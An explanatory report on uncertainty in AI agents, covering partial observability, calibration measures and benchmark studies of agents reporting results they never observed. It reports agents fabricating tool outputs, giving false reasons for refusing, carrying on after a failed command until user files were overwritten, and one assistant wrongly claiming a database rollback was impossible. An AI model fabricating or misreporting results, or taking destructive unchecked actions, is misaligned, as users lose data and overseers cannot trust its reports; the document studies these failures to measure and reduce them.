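# How AI agents can represent uncertainty about their environment and tell observed from inferred feedback

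## What an agent observes, what it infers and what calibration means

An AI agent is a computer system that works on a task by taking an action, receiving a result and using it to choose the next action. In most current agents, a large language model (a program that generates text by predicting what comes next) chooses the actions, which are commands, searches or file edits. The agent never observes its whole environment. It has only the results of its actions and what it concluded from them or assumed without them. Work on how an agent should distinguish these, and how much confidence each deserves, draws on an older theory of decisions under partial observation and on the statistics of forecasting.

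In this report, the *environment state* is the set of facts about the world that are relevant to the task, such as which files exist, whether or not the agent can see them. *Observed feedback* is a signal that the environment produced and the agent received, such as the output of a command. *Inferred feedback* is a result that the agent concludes or predicts without having received it. A *self-generated signal* is any text, simulated outcome or summary that the agent produces and that later enters its own input. Inferred feedback often reaches the agent as a self-generated signal, but "inferred" means that the agent has not received the result from the environment, while "self-generated" means that the agent produced the signal itself. A *confident error* is a wrong claim or action to which the agent assigned high confidence.

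### The agent loop

The software around the model that runs its commands and returns their results is called a *harness*. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes how the harness of Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, carries out one turn. It first builds a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model receives the prompt as a sequence of tokens (numbered fragments of text) and generates more tokens, which form either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a directory. If the model writes a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model writes a message to the user.

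Each new prompt normally contains the whole of the previous one, followed by the model's latest reasoning, the command it wrote and the command's output. When the model ends a turn with a message such as "I added a diagram" and the user replies, the harness puts both the message and the reply into the next prompt, so the model's report on its own work becomes part of the material it works from.

Codex does label these items. A tool output has the type "function_call_output" and an identifier that links it to the call that produced it, so the harness can tell a command's output from the model's reasoning. Messages also have a role (system, developer, user or assistant), but the role indicates how much weight the content should have, not whether anyone observed it. For example, Codex sends the name of the current working directory, a fact about the machine, with the role "user", which it also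 uses for the user's own requests. The model receives any labels that remain in the prompt as tokens in the same stream as the content.

The model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, so when a long task pushes the conversation past a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items. In an early version, the replacement was a summary written by the model. Such a summary can keep the sentence "the tests passed" after the test output is gone.

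### A directory that may not exist

Suppose a user asks an agent to put three files, `jan.txt`, `feb.txt` and `mar.txt`, into a new directory called `archive`. The agent orders the directory to be created and gets back a blank. It then moves the files. Its record looks like this:

| Item in the record | Status | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Observed | What the user asked for |
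| "I will create the directory first" | Self-generated | The agent's plan |
| The command `mkdir archive` | Self-generated | That the agent issued an order |
| A blank output | Observed | That no text came back |
| "The directory now exists" | Self-generated text stating inferred feedback | Nothing about the disk |
| Three commands, each moving one file to `archive` | Self-generated | That the agent issued three more orders |
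| Three blank outputs | Observed | That no text came back |
| "All three files are in `archive`" | Self-generated text stating inferred feedback | Nothing about the disk |

The claim that the directory exists may well be true. A successful `mkdir` normally produces blank output. According to the *mkdir(1p)* page of the POSIX Programmer's Manual, part of the standard for Unix-like systems, the command doesn't use standard output, the channel for ordinary results. It sends error messages to a separate channel, standard error, and returns an exit status, which is zero on success and greater than zero if an error occurred. If the harness passes on the exit status, the model can observe whether the command succeeded. The running example assumes a harness that passes on only standard output, which is blank after both success and failure. Running one more command to list the directory's contents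 would settle the question.

The unverified belief does damage in the second group of commands. According to the *mv(1p)* page of the POSIX Programmer's Manual, a move command treats its last argument as a file name if it doesn't name an existing directory. If `archive` does not exist, the first command renames `jan.txt` to `archive`, the second overwrites that file with `feb.txt`, and the third overwrites it again with `mar.txt`. The contents of `jan.txt` and `feb.txt` are lost, and all three commands may have finished without an error.

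Something very close to this happened in July 2025 to Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who was trying out Google's Gemini CLI on Windows. WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) reports that the agent's `mkdir` command failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked. The Windows move command then renamed each file to the same name, overwriting the previous one, until only the last survived. The account rests on Gupta's own post-mortem, in which he attributed the loss to the lack of a "read-after-write" check, meaning that the agent did not check the disk after a command that should have changed it.

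Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, annotated a failure that took longer to surface, from a run on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. An agent running on GPT-5 tried to change into a code repository at its second step. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built a website in the wrong directory. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the version-control program reported that there was no repository there. Acting on an unverified assumption about the task or environment was the decisive error in 30.7% of the failed runs they studied.

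Agents also misread explicit messages. In another of their cases, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro received the message `sudo: not found`, which means that the program for running commands with administrator rights is missing. The agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the directory the user wanted, and built a substitute elsewhere. Later it checked the access rules on the substitute and found them all in place. Both outputs were accurate, but the first showed only that the program was missing, and the second concerned the wrong directory. Labelling each item by its source would not have caught either mistake, because the agent went wrong in what it inferred from the messages it observed.

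### Partial observability

The standard mathematical description of this situation is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, which Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) describe for language-model agents in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*. The environment is in some *state* that the agent cannot see directly. When the agent takes an *action*, the environment moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. In their example, a command to turn off the lights works 90% of the time, and network delays or system errors leave the lights on the other 10%. The agent then receives an *observation*, which is a partial view of the state. The environment also gives a *reward*, a number that scores the action in the state where the agent took it. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current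 state and action, so earlier history matters only through its effect on the current state.

In the example, the state includes whether `archive` is on the disk, the action is the `mkdir` command and the observation is the blank output. The reward is harder to identify. In Lin, Ning and colleagues' loop, a reward follows every action, but many real tasks do not work that way. On Terminal-Bench, a run passes only if the final environment state satisfies a set of tests. Intermediate steps receive no reward, so an agent in the middle of a task sees outputs but no score.

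Since the state is hidden, the agent has to act on a *belief state*. In the classical theory, this is a probability distribution over the environment's possible states, given everything the agent has done and observed. For example, the agent might assign an 85% probability to the directory existing and 15% to it not existing. A later section explains how to update this distribution. Lin, Ning and colleagues use the term more loosely, for an agent's internal and subjective understanding of its environment, and they let the observation depend on what the agent already believes. This departs from the classical theory, where the observation depends only on the state and the action, but it suits the `sudo` case, in which the agent read more into a message than it contained.

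*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) divides the environment state into a visible part and a hidden part, in a way that suits software agents well. The visible part is the log of everything that has passed between agent, user and tools, which the agent can read in full. The hidden part is the state of the system's database, which the agent can reach only through tool calls. For an agent that handles flight bookings, the conversation is in the log and the seat reservations are in the database. The log and the system's actual state can differ. After a failed `mkdir`, for example, the log contains a command to create `archive` but the disk contains no such directory, and an agent that consults only its log will not notice the discrepancy.

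### Uncertainty about the state, the action and the tool

An agent in the directory example can be unsure of three things, which call for different remedies. It can be unsure of the environment state, such as whether `archive` is on the disk. It can be unsure of its own action, including whether the user wanted the new directory here or inside the project folder, and whether `mkdir archive` was the right command for that. It can also be unsure of the tool, including whether the harness passes on error messages and whether the file listing shows the disk as it is now or as it was a minute ago. Resolving one of these uncertainties may not resolve the others, so an agent might know for certain that the directory exists and still have put it in the wrong place.

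Oh and colleagues give part of this distinction a mathematical form. They measure uncertainty by entropy, a quantity that is zero when an outcome is certain and grows as the possible outcomes become more numerous and more evenly likely. Writing A for actions, O for observations, E for environment states and *i* for the turn, they break the uncertainty of a whole run into a sum:

U(run) = U(E₀, O₀) + Σᵢ [ U(Aᵢ | Eᵢ₋₁, Oᵢ₋₁) + U(Oᵢ | Aᵢ, Eᵢ) ]

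The term outside the sum covers the initial task and request. Inside the sum, the first term is the uncertainty of the agent's next action given what has happened so far, and the second is the uncertainty of what the user or tool sends back. The state has no term of its own after the start because Oh and colleagues make the simplifying assumption that a fixed rule updates it. The formula therefore describes how unpredictable a run is to someone who knows the state at each turn. The agent doesn't know the state, so its doubt about whether the directory exists has to be represented separately, in a belief state.

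The action term measures how much the model's choice of action varies, not whether the action is right. A model that would write `mkdir archive` every time has an action entropy of zero even if the user wanted the directory elsewhere.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) sorts the sources of uncertainty by what an agent could do about each. The agent can ask the user about an ambiguous request, look up missing knowledge, and verify results by repeating a query or consulting a second source when tools are unreliable or parts of the environment are hidden. The paper also lists errors that accumulate from earlier steps and errors passed between agents. A single confidence figure that combines all these sources does not show the agent which remedy to choose. Lin, Lan and colleagues also argue that an agent cannot estimate the noise in an external tool by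 introspection. For example, a model may be sure its command is correct but have no information about whether the harness drops error messages.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are two standard ways to evaluate an agent's numerical confidence in its claims. Confidence is *calibrated* when it matches how often the claims are true, so that 80% of the claims made with 80% confidence are true. *Discrimination* is how well confidence scores separate correct claims from wrong ones by ranking the correct ones higher. Scores can have either property without the other.

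Suppose an agent makes ten claims of the form "the directory now exists", each at 90% confidence, and a later check of the disk confirms six of them. The usual summary of miscalibration, the *expected calibration error*, groups claims with similar confidence into bins and averages the gap between each bin's average confidence and its share of true claims, weighting each bin by its number of claims. All ten claims here fall into one bin, so the error is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.

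The *Brier score*, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower is better. The six true claims contribute (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 each and the four false ones (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 each, which gives (0.06 + 3.24) / 10 = 0.33. Squaring penalizes confident errors heavily, so one false claim at 90% confidence adds as much to the total as 81 true ones.

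If the agent had stated 60% for all ten claims, its calibration error would be zero and its Brier score 0.24. But the estimates wouldn't help it decide which directories to check, because they would all be the same. Lin, Lan and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always states the average success rate is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which predictions are more likely to be correct.

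The common measure of discrimination is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true claim received higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is a perfect ranking. Four ways of assigning confidence to the same ten claims, six true and four false, show how the measures separate:

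| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% for five claims, four of them true; 40% for five, two of them true | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 80% for the six true claims, 30% for the four false | 0.24 | 0.06 | 1.00 |

The agent in the last row is badly calibrated, because its 80% claims are always true and its 30% claims are always false, but it is the most useful of the four. A rule to check the disk whenever confidence falls below 50% would catch every missing directory without any unnecessary checks. This agent has the best Brier score because that measure rewards both calibration and separation, but its expected calibration error is worse than that of the agent that says 60% every time.

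The calibration error also depends on how the analyst draws the bins. If all ten claims in the last row go into one wide bin, their average confidence and their share of true claims are both 60%, so the calibration error drops from 0.24 to zero with no change in the agent. Lin, Lan and colleagues note that the number and type of bins can change which of several methods ranks first, so a calibration error reported without its binning scheme is hard to compare with another.

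All of these measures require knowing whether each claim is true. A file listing is enough to check "the directory exists", but it may be impossible to check "this was the right next step" until the task is over, because whether a step served its purpose can depend on what the agent does afterwards. Even when the confidence figures for separate steps are perfectly calibrated, multiplying them does not generally give a calibrated figure for the whole run, a problem that a later section covers.

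## How often agents report results they never observed

In July 2025, Gemini CLI lost a user's files after a `mkdir` failure went unnoticed. Attempts to reverse the damage reportedly failed too, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*. The user's GitHub post about the loss has since disappeared, according to ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse into why developers*. The same article covers the opposite mistake, made a few days earlier by the AI assistant on the coding platform Replit. The assistant told a user, Jason Lemkin, that it had destroyed every version of his database and that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked.

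Incidents like these don't show how often agents report results they haven't observed. Measuring that requires a record of every tool call and a way to know what the correct call would have returned.

### Simulated tools and a fixed-rule validator

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) met both requirements with simulated tools. Most of the tasks involve weather, calendars, medical records or shopping, and each domain has three tools written as Python functions. Most of the tools compute their output from the arguments of the call, so the same query about London's weather always returns the same temperature. Anyone can repeat the call later and recover what the agent saw or should have seen. The calendar is an exception because several sessions shared it, so for calendar tasks Gurram used the output the agent received from the correct call.

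Gurram then wrote a *validator*, a program that scores each run by fixed rules without consulting a language model. It works out from the user's request which calls the agent should have made, and checks four things:

- **Tools:** whether every required tool ran.
- **Parameters:** whether each call ran with the right arguments, such as the right city.
- **State:** whether the agent made exactly the changes the user asked for, such as one new calendar event. This applies only to tasks that change something.
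- **Answer:** whether the final answer contains every required value, and whether each temperature, price or date in it comes from the correct tool output, the request or a simple calculation on them.

To test the simulator, Gurram replayed all 10,396 successful calls in the logs whose results depend only on their arguments. The outputs matched every time, except for the run dates in forecasts. Gurram developed the validator's rules while looking at parts of the data the rules were later used to score, so they are less independent of the results.

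The study re-scored 33,583 runs by 13 agents, but its main fabrication rates come from a subset of 2,150 runs, with 50 or 200 per model. The models include GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and several small open-weight models. All are older and considerably weaker than the strongest models of October 2026.

### Answers written before the tool runs

Gurram counted a run as fabricated if no tool had returned any output but the final answer asserted a result or a completed action that could only have come from a tool. Refusals, placeholders and statements of intent did not count. The fabrication rate was 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o had only 50 runs, so its result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%.

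These figures are lower bounds. Gurram checked the rule against a language model's verdicts, which matched the rule on 96% of the cases it flagged, but the rule missed about a third of the cases the language model flagged. By the language model's verdicts, Gemini 2.0 Flash fabricated results in 65.5% of its runs, excluding pure placeholders. Gurram treats those verdicts as provisional until people have labelled the same runs.

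Most of the fabrication came about through a detail of the harness. The agents used a text format in which the model writes a line beginning "Action:" to call a tool and a line beginning "Final Answer:" to finish. For a question about the weather in Mumbai, a fabricated run goes like this:

1. The model writes an action line that requests the weather in Mumbai.
2. The harness has not set a *stop sequence*, a string that makes the model stop generating, so the model keeps writing. In the same completion (one uninterrupted stretch of output) it adds a final answer with a temperature in it.
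3. The harness's parser, the code that reads the model's output and decides what to run, gives priority to a final answer. It finds one and ends the run.
4. The weather tool never runs. The user receives the temperature that the model expected.

Among the proprietary models, 469 runs ended without a tool call. In 462 of them, the model had written an action and a final answer in the same completion.

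The harness made fabrication possible, but the models differed in how often they skipped their tools and how often they then made up a result. GPT-4o mini ended 120 of its 200 runs without a tool call, and the language-model judge found a fabricated result in 29 of them. GPT-4.1 mini ended only 30 of its 200 runs that way, but the judge found a fabricated result in 28. Their overall fabrication rates are therefore almost the same, at 14.5% and 14.0%.

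The interface also changes how often a model calls tools. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of its runs in this harness and in 93.5% under *native function calling*, where the model writes tool calls in a structured format that the harness handles separately from the model's answers. A fabrication rate therefore describes a particular model in a particular harness. Gurram expects that native function calling, a stop sequence after the action line, or a parser that rejects answers following an unexecuted action would prevent much of the fabrication.

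Simulated tools probably don't explain the results. In a pilot with four OpenAI models and a separate set of 80 tasks, the models answered confidently without a successful tool call in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones, such as web search and a Python interpreter. That difference is within the range Gurram had decided in advance to treat as equivalent. GPT-4.1, however, fabricated noticeably less with real tools.

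### One wrong argument

An agent can also go wrong when its tool does run. Gurram tested this by giving the same model the same task twice, once normally and once with an altered first tool call. After the model wrote the call but before the tool ran, the harness replaced one argument with a wrong but valid value, for example by changing London to Manchester or moving a date by 180 days. The agent couldn't reject the change, so it could recover only by noticing that the output was wrong and repeating the call.

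Across 1,085 such pairs from seven models, the share of wrong outcomes rose from 52.4% in the normal runs to 74.5% in the altered runs, a difference of 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 25.5). Agents completed 516 tasks correctly in the normal run and got 286 of those wrong when the argument was changed. In only 47 pairs was the normal run wrong and the altered run correct. In the 376 pairs where the altered run called at least one tool and none of its calls failed a format check, the error rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. This last comparison is only descriptive, because Gurram selected those pairs by what happened after the change.

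In 157 of the 286 spoiled tasks, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument, and in 135 of those 157, its answer also contained values that the correct output did not support. As in the `sudo` case, the agent observed a real output but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Here it concluded that the output answered its question about London. A record of the output's source would expose this error only if it also included the argument with which the tool actually ran. The altered calls produced no error messages, so Gurram's runtime monitor, which a later section covers, reacted to them no more often than to normal calls.

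Two models barely changed. One of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, ran no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, so there was usually no call to corrupt. In an earlier version of the analysis, Gurram had credited it with rejecting 95% of the wrong inputs. An agent that makes up its results is unaffected by bad tool output, so it will score well on a robustness test that looks only at the difference between the two runs.

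### Why other scoring methods missed most of the effect

Gurram applied three other scoring methods to the same pairs. The first was a string-matching rule that accepted an answer if it shared certain words with a stored reference. The second used GPT-4o mini as a judge to compare each answer with the reference, and the third took a majority vote of three language-model judges making the same comparison.

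| Scoring method | Errors in normal runs | Errors with one wrong argument | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator | 52.4% | 74.5% | +22.0 |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 51.4% | 56.0% | +4.6 |
| Majority of three language-model judges | 67.2% | 69.7% | +2.5 |
| String matching | 35.0% | 31.8% | −3.2 |

The references were the weak point because they described tasks without stating the answers. A typical one reads "Weather analysis for Mumbai". In the sample that Gurram inspected, no reference contained a value that wasn't already in the user's request. An answer with an invented temperature for Mumbai therefore passes the string-matching rule as easily as one with the right temperature. The same reference gives a language-model judge no information about what the weather tool returned. The three-judge panel also marked two thirds of the answers wrong even in normal runs,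 which left few answers that could change from right to wrong.

The scoring method matters most for the agents that fabricate the most. On the same 306 normal runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% by string matching and 5.6% by the validator.

Human readers had the same difficulty. Three annotators labelled 100 runs using the task descriptions and agreed closely with one another, but their majority verdict differed from the validator's on 18 of the 85 runs it could score. Gurram checked those 18 against the correct tool outputs, which supported the validator in 16 cases and the annotators in none. The other two were unclear. In eight of the 18, the agent had run no tool and had described a plausible result. A fabricated answer can look right to anyone who sees only the answer, so detecting it requires a log of the tool calls and their outputs.

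### When a tool runs but returns nothing usable

A tool can also run without returning the value needed. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced a model to call a tool whose output could not answer the question, however often the model retried. The questions were about values in fictional company systems, such as a bank account balance, which the model could not have known from training.

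They counted two kinds of response as dishonest. In one, the model stated a value without warning that it might be wrong. In the other, it declined but gave a false reason, such as claiming that it had no access to account balances. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, under a prompt that told it to base its answers on the tool's output, 14.1% of responses were dishonest. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the output said that something had gone wrong:

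| What the tool returned | Status in the output | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| A server error | error | 0.0% |
| A timeout | error | 0.0% |
| A message cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| No data | ok | 8.1% |
| Data without the requested field | ok | 14.0% |
| An outdated or unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| A corrupted value, such as `#Zx!!` | ok | 23.3% |
| The placeholder `[REDACTED]` | ok | 45.3% |

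The model reported a failure honestly when it was explicit in the output, but often failed to do so when it had to infer the failure. An agent that sees blank output after `mkdir` is in a similar position if the harness drops the error message and exit status.

Sethi and colleagues use "fabrication" more broadly than Gurram does. Their definition includes reporting `#Zx!!` as the account balance, where the tool did return those characters and the model failed to recognise that they were useless. The two highest rates in the table come from cases where something already fills the place of the answer and the model can pass it on, so they are not rates of pure invention.

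Among 5,111 responses, Sethi and colleagues found only one that gave a value and warned that it might be unreliable. A user reading these answers could not have told from the wording which values were supported.

Agents may report results they never observed partly because their prompts give them no alternative to answering. Sethi and colleagues found that none of the standard prompts in nine widely used agent frameworks included instructions for what to do when a tool fails. When they added an instruction to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before each answer, dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Telling the model to check the output, without naming a failure state, only reduced the rate to 6.5%.

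Most of these results come from one model, and a larger model from the same family labelled the responses. The researchers validated its labels against those of one human annotator on 30 examples. Three other models, tested under fewer conditions, showed the same pattern across prompts, with higher rates for the smaller ones.

### When the last action changed nothing

Clicking a link or sending a message returns no value to report, but an agent can still assume that it worked. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, tested this as part of a wider study of agents' unfaithful actions, which they divide by what the action contradicts:

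- **The task instructions.** The agent pursues a goal that the user did not set, or calls functions that don't exist.
- **The interaction history.** It repeats a step it has already completed, or ignores the result of an earlier one.
- **The current observation.** It clicks a button that isn't on the page, or acts as if it had reached a page that it has not.

Agents rarely make the same mistake at the same point twice, so their mistakes are hard to reproduce. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran agents on existing benchmarks and looked for moments where the agent had enough information to choose correctly but was at risk of going wrong. They saved the complete input at each moment and gave it to every model they tested, asking only for the next action.

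In one group of these tests, the agent's last action had no effect. Some took place in a simulated software company where the agent exchanges messages with colleagues. After the agent clicked to open a chat with a different colleague, the researchers replaced the resulting screen with the one from before the click, which showed the old chat still open. A faithful agent would notice this and try again. In one failure, the model reasoned that it "should now be in a chat window with Huang Jie" and wrote the message intended for her. In a related case, an agent that had to tell several users about their invalid passwords sent one user's information to another.

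Another language model, o4-mini, scored the responses, giving the lowest score when an agent carried on as if the action had succeeded. The share of such responses ranged from 20.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 56.4% for two Llama models with 70 billion parameters. It was 26.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 38.5% for GPT-4o.

Some agents did notice the problem and then made up the information they had failed to obtain. One could not get the chat program to work and recognised that it had no answer from a colleague, so it filled a project plan with roles and salaries that it assumed were standard for the industry.

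Models did even worse when the user asked for something that did not exist. In one task, the agent had to sort a list by "Company eye", a randomly generated column name that did not appear on the page. A GPT-4o agent selected "Company" instead and did not report the mismatch. Depending on the model, 34.8% to 65.0% of responses to such requests counted as hallucinated, even though the agents could have reported that the task was infeasible.

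These percentages don't measure how often agents make such mistakes in ordinary work, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately picked moments at which agents tend to fail. They also tested only one step, so agents had no chance to notice an error on the next screen. The judge's scores are somewhat noisy, matching human labels on 75.6% of a 160-item sample. However, the judge had more information than those in Gurram's comparison, because its instructions included the agent's reasoning and the fact that the last action had changed nothing. The models date from 2024 to the first half of 2025.

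### Somewhat newer models

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested several later models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Grok 4.3, but still none of the strongest models of October 2026. The harness collected tool calls separately and ran them before asking for a final answer, so a parser could not accept an answer in place of a call the model had written. In 750 of the 1,000 tasks, the model needed a tool, and the tool returned a value chosen to contradict what the model was likely to remember, so you could usually detect an answer that ignored the tool.

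The 19 models in the main comparison rarely added invented data after calling the tool, doing so in 0.1% to 2.4% of the tasks that needed one. They failed to make a valid call far more often, in 12% to 29% of these tasks. The failure rate was 15.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14.2% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

Soni's low fabrication rates cannot be compared with Gurram's 0% to 42.5%, because the two studies define fabrication differently. Gurram counts any result that an agent asserts without tool output. Soni counts "output fabrication" only when a tool has run, so a model that states a remembered share price without looking it up is classed as skipping the tool, as is a model that gives no figure at all. Soni's results do suggest that models rarely invent results after a call when the interface runs each call before requesting the answer. They don't show how many of the skipped calls ended in a confident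 answer that the model had never checked.

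## Why a model that predicts text treats its own actions as evidence

When an agent writes "The directory now exists" after a blank output, the sentence goes into its next prompt and can influence everything the model writes afterwards. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains why a model that learned by predicting other people's text might take such a sentence as evidence that the directory exists. People usually write that a directory exists because they have seen it, so the sentence is good evidence in the training text. It isn't evidence when the model has only guessed, but a model that handles all text alike will still become more confident that the directory exists. The paper uses the term *self-delusion* for an agent taking its own actions as evidence about the world. An "action" here is anything the model generates, whether a command or a word.

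### Two boxes, a prize and a frog

Their smallest example has two closed boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is opens that box in every round. A model learns to predict records of these rounds, which include the expert's choice of box and what was inside it, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

Write θ for the box that holds the prize, *a* for the box that the player opens and *o* for its contents. Three probabilities define the problem:

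- P(θ) = 1/2 for each box.
- P(a | θ) = 1 if a = θ and 0 otherwise, because the expert never opens the wrong box.
- P(o = prize | θ, a) = 1 if a = θ and 0 otherwise.

The model predicts well when the expert is the one acting. It has no information about which box the expert will open, so it gives each a probability of one half. Once the expert opens box 1, the model can infer that the prize is there and predict it with certainty, and that prediction will always be correct.

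Now the model plays in the expert's place. It samples its action from its own prediction of what the expert would do, so it opens a box at random. Suppose it opens box 1. If it updates as it did when watching the expert, it infers that the prize is in box 1, because the expert would have opened that box only if the prize were there. It would have been just as certain about box 2 if it had opened that one, but either way it finds a frog half the time.

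The expert's choice was informative because the prize's location, θ, caused it. The location also determines what is in the opened box, so θ is a hidden common cause, or *confounder*, of the action and the observation. The model's own choice is a coin toss, so it is unrelated to the location.

### Conditioning and intervening

*Conditioning* on an action means updating on it as if the expert had chosen it. To represent an action that the agent chose without knowing θ, Ortega and colleagues use the *do-operator* from causal inference. They write do(a) instead of *a* to show that something outside the modelled process set the action. This removes the link from θ to the action and leaves the other links in place. Treating an action this way is called *intervening*.

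In the box problem, intervening leaves the probabilities where they were:

P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = 1/2

P(prize | do(a)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

Once the agent has seen what is in the box, the two methods give these posteriors (probabilities after the evidence), where ∝ means "proportional to":

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The only difference is the factor P(a | θ), the evidence that the expert's choice would have provided. Intervening removes this factor but keeps P(o | θ, a), so the agent still learns from the results of its action.

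| Probability that the prize is in box 1 | Conditioning | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model chooses | 50% | 50% |
| After it opens box 1 at random, before it looks inside | 100% | 50% |
| After it finds a frog in box 1 | Undefined | 0% |

The last entry for conditioning is undefined because the model had assigned the frog probability zero. Both arrangements now have probability zero, so the formula gives 0/0. The model that intervenes, after seeing the frog, assigns probability one to the prize being in the other box.

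An agent must know the direction of causation to treat its actions correctly as interventions. If opening a box made the prize appear in it, the agent's choice would be evidence about the location, and P(θ | do(a)) would equal P(θ | a). In the directory example, the command `mkdir archive` can create the directory, so an agent that has issued it has good reason to raise its estimate that the directory exists. But writing "The directory now exists" has no effect on the disk, so it should not change the agent's estimate.

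Reinforcement learning (training by reward) usually avoids this problem because its standard mathematics keeps the agent outside the probabilistic model. An action only selects which distribution the next observation comes from, which gives the second posterior automatically. The problem arises when one model predicts both actions and observations, as a language model does. Ortega and colleagues compare the remedy to a mechanism in the brain. When the motor system issues a command, it also sends a copy to the sensory system, which can then distinguish the body's own movements from outside events. This is one hypothesis for why people can't tickle themselves.

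### A bandit with five arms

The same distortion can build up over many steps. Ortega and colleagues simulated it with a *bandit*, a standard test problem in which a player repeatedly chooses between slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. One of the five arms pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best, but pulls it only 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time.

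The expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one, so a model that conditions multiplies an arm's odds by six merely for having pulled it. A reward multiplies the odds by only three, and a missing reward divides them by three. Each arm starts at 20%, and one pull has the following effect:

| Probability that the pulled arm is the best | Conditioning | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
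| After a reward | 82% | 43% |
| After no reward | 33% | 8% |

A model that treats its own actions as evidence becomes more confident that an arm is the right one after pulling it and getting nothing. A wrong arm pays out about once in four pulls. One payout in four pulls should divide the odds that the arm is right by nine, relative to an untried arm, but the model multiplies them by 144 because it also counts its own pulls as evidence.

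The published illustration has three runs of 20 rounds for each method. With conditioning, the agent pulled the same wrong arm in 19 rounds of one run, pulled a different wrong arm in 14 rounds of another, and settled on the best arm in the third. With intervention, the agent explored more widely at first in all three runs and pulled the best arm in at least four of the last five rounds of each. Three runs per method are too few to establish how often conditioning fails.

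In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with 100 pulls per episode and averaged the results over ten training runs. They trained a neural network with memory to imitate the expert, then let it play on its own. Its choices closely matched the conditioning formula's predictions, and it did much worse than the expert. The network was trained on the expert's records, where past actions are informative, so it learned to condition on its own actions without being programmed to.

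### From boxes to words

For a language model, the hidden common cause is whatever the writers of its training text knew but did not write down. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". That guess then becomes part of the model's input. Most people who name a paper's author know who it is, so the model has statistical grounds for repeating the name with more confidence.

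Suppose the agent in the directory example starts with an 85% probability that `archive` exists, and that writers in its training text were ten times as likely to write "The directory now exists" when the directory was there as when it was not. If the agent writes that sentence and conditions on it, the probability rises to 98%, although the agent has received nothing new from the disk. If it treats the sentence as its own intervention instead, the probability stays at 85%.

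To treat its own words as interventions rather than evidence, a model has to handle a word it wrote differently from the same word written by a user. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating the two as separate symbols, which greatly increases the number of histories a model has to learn. A language with two words has 8 possible three-word histories, but 64 if each word can come from either party. Current harnesses mark who produced each item, but training still has to teach the model what the marks imply.

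### When the delusion is large or small

Without a hidden common cause, conditioning and intervening give the same answer. If the player in the box problem can see where the prize is, its choice of box adds nothing to what it knows. Informative observations can also make a hidden cause harmless. If the best arm of the bandit always gave a reward and the others never did, a single pull without a reward would rule an arm out, even if the model had multiplied that arm's odds of being best by six.

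Vuorio and colleagues varied how random the expert and the environment were. Conditioning matched the expert's performance only when the expert was more random than the environment. They found the same dependence with a simulated running robot whose target speed only the expert knew. The imitator received a signal showing whether it was too fast or too slow. When the signal was reliable, ordinary imitation did as well as a method that consulted the expert during training, so they randomized the signal 20% of the time. Ordinary imitation then did much worse than a version that knew the target speed.

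By this reasoning, the blank output after `mkdir` in the directory example is close to the worst case, because it gives the agent no evidence to outweigh its own sentence.

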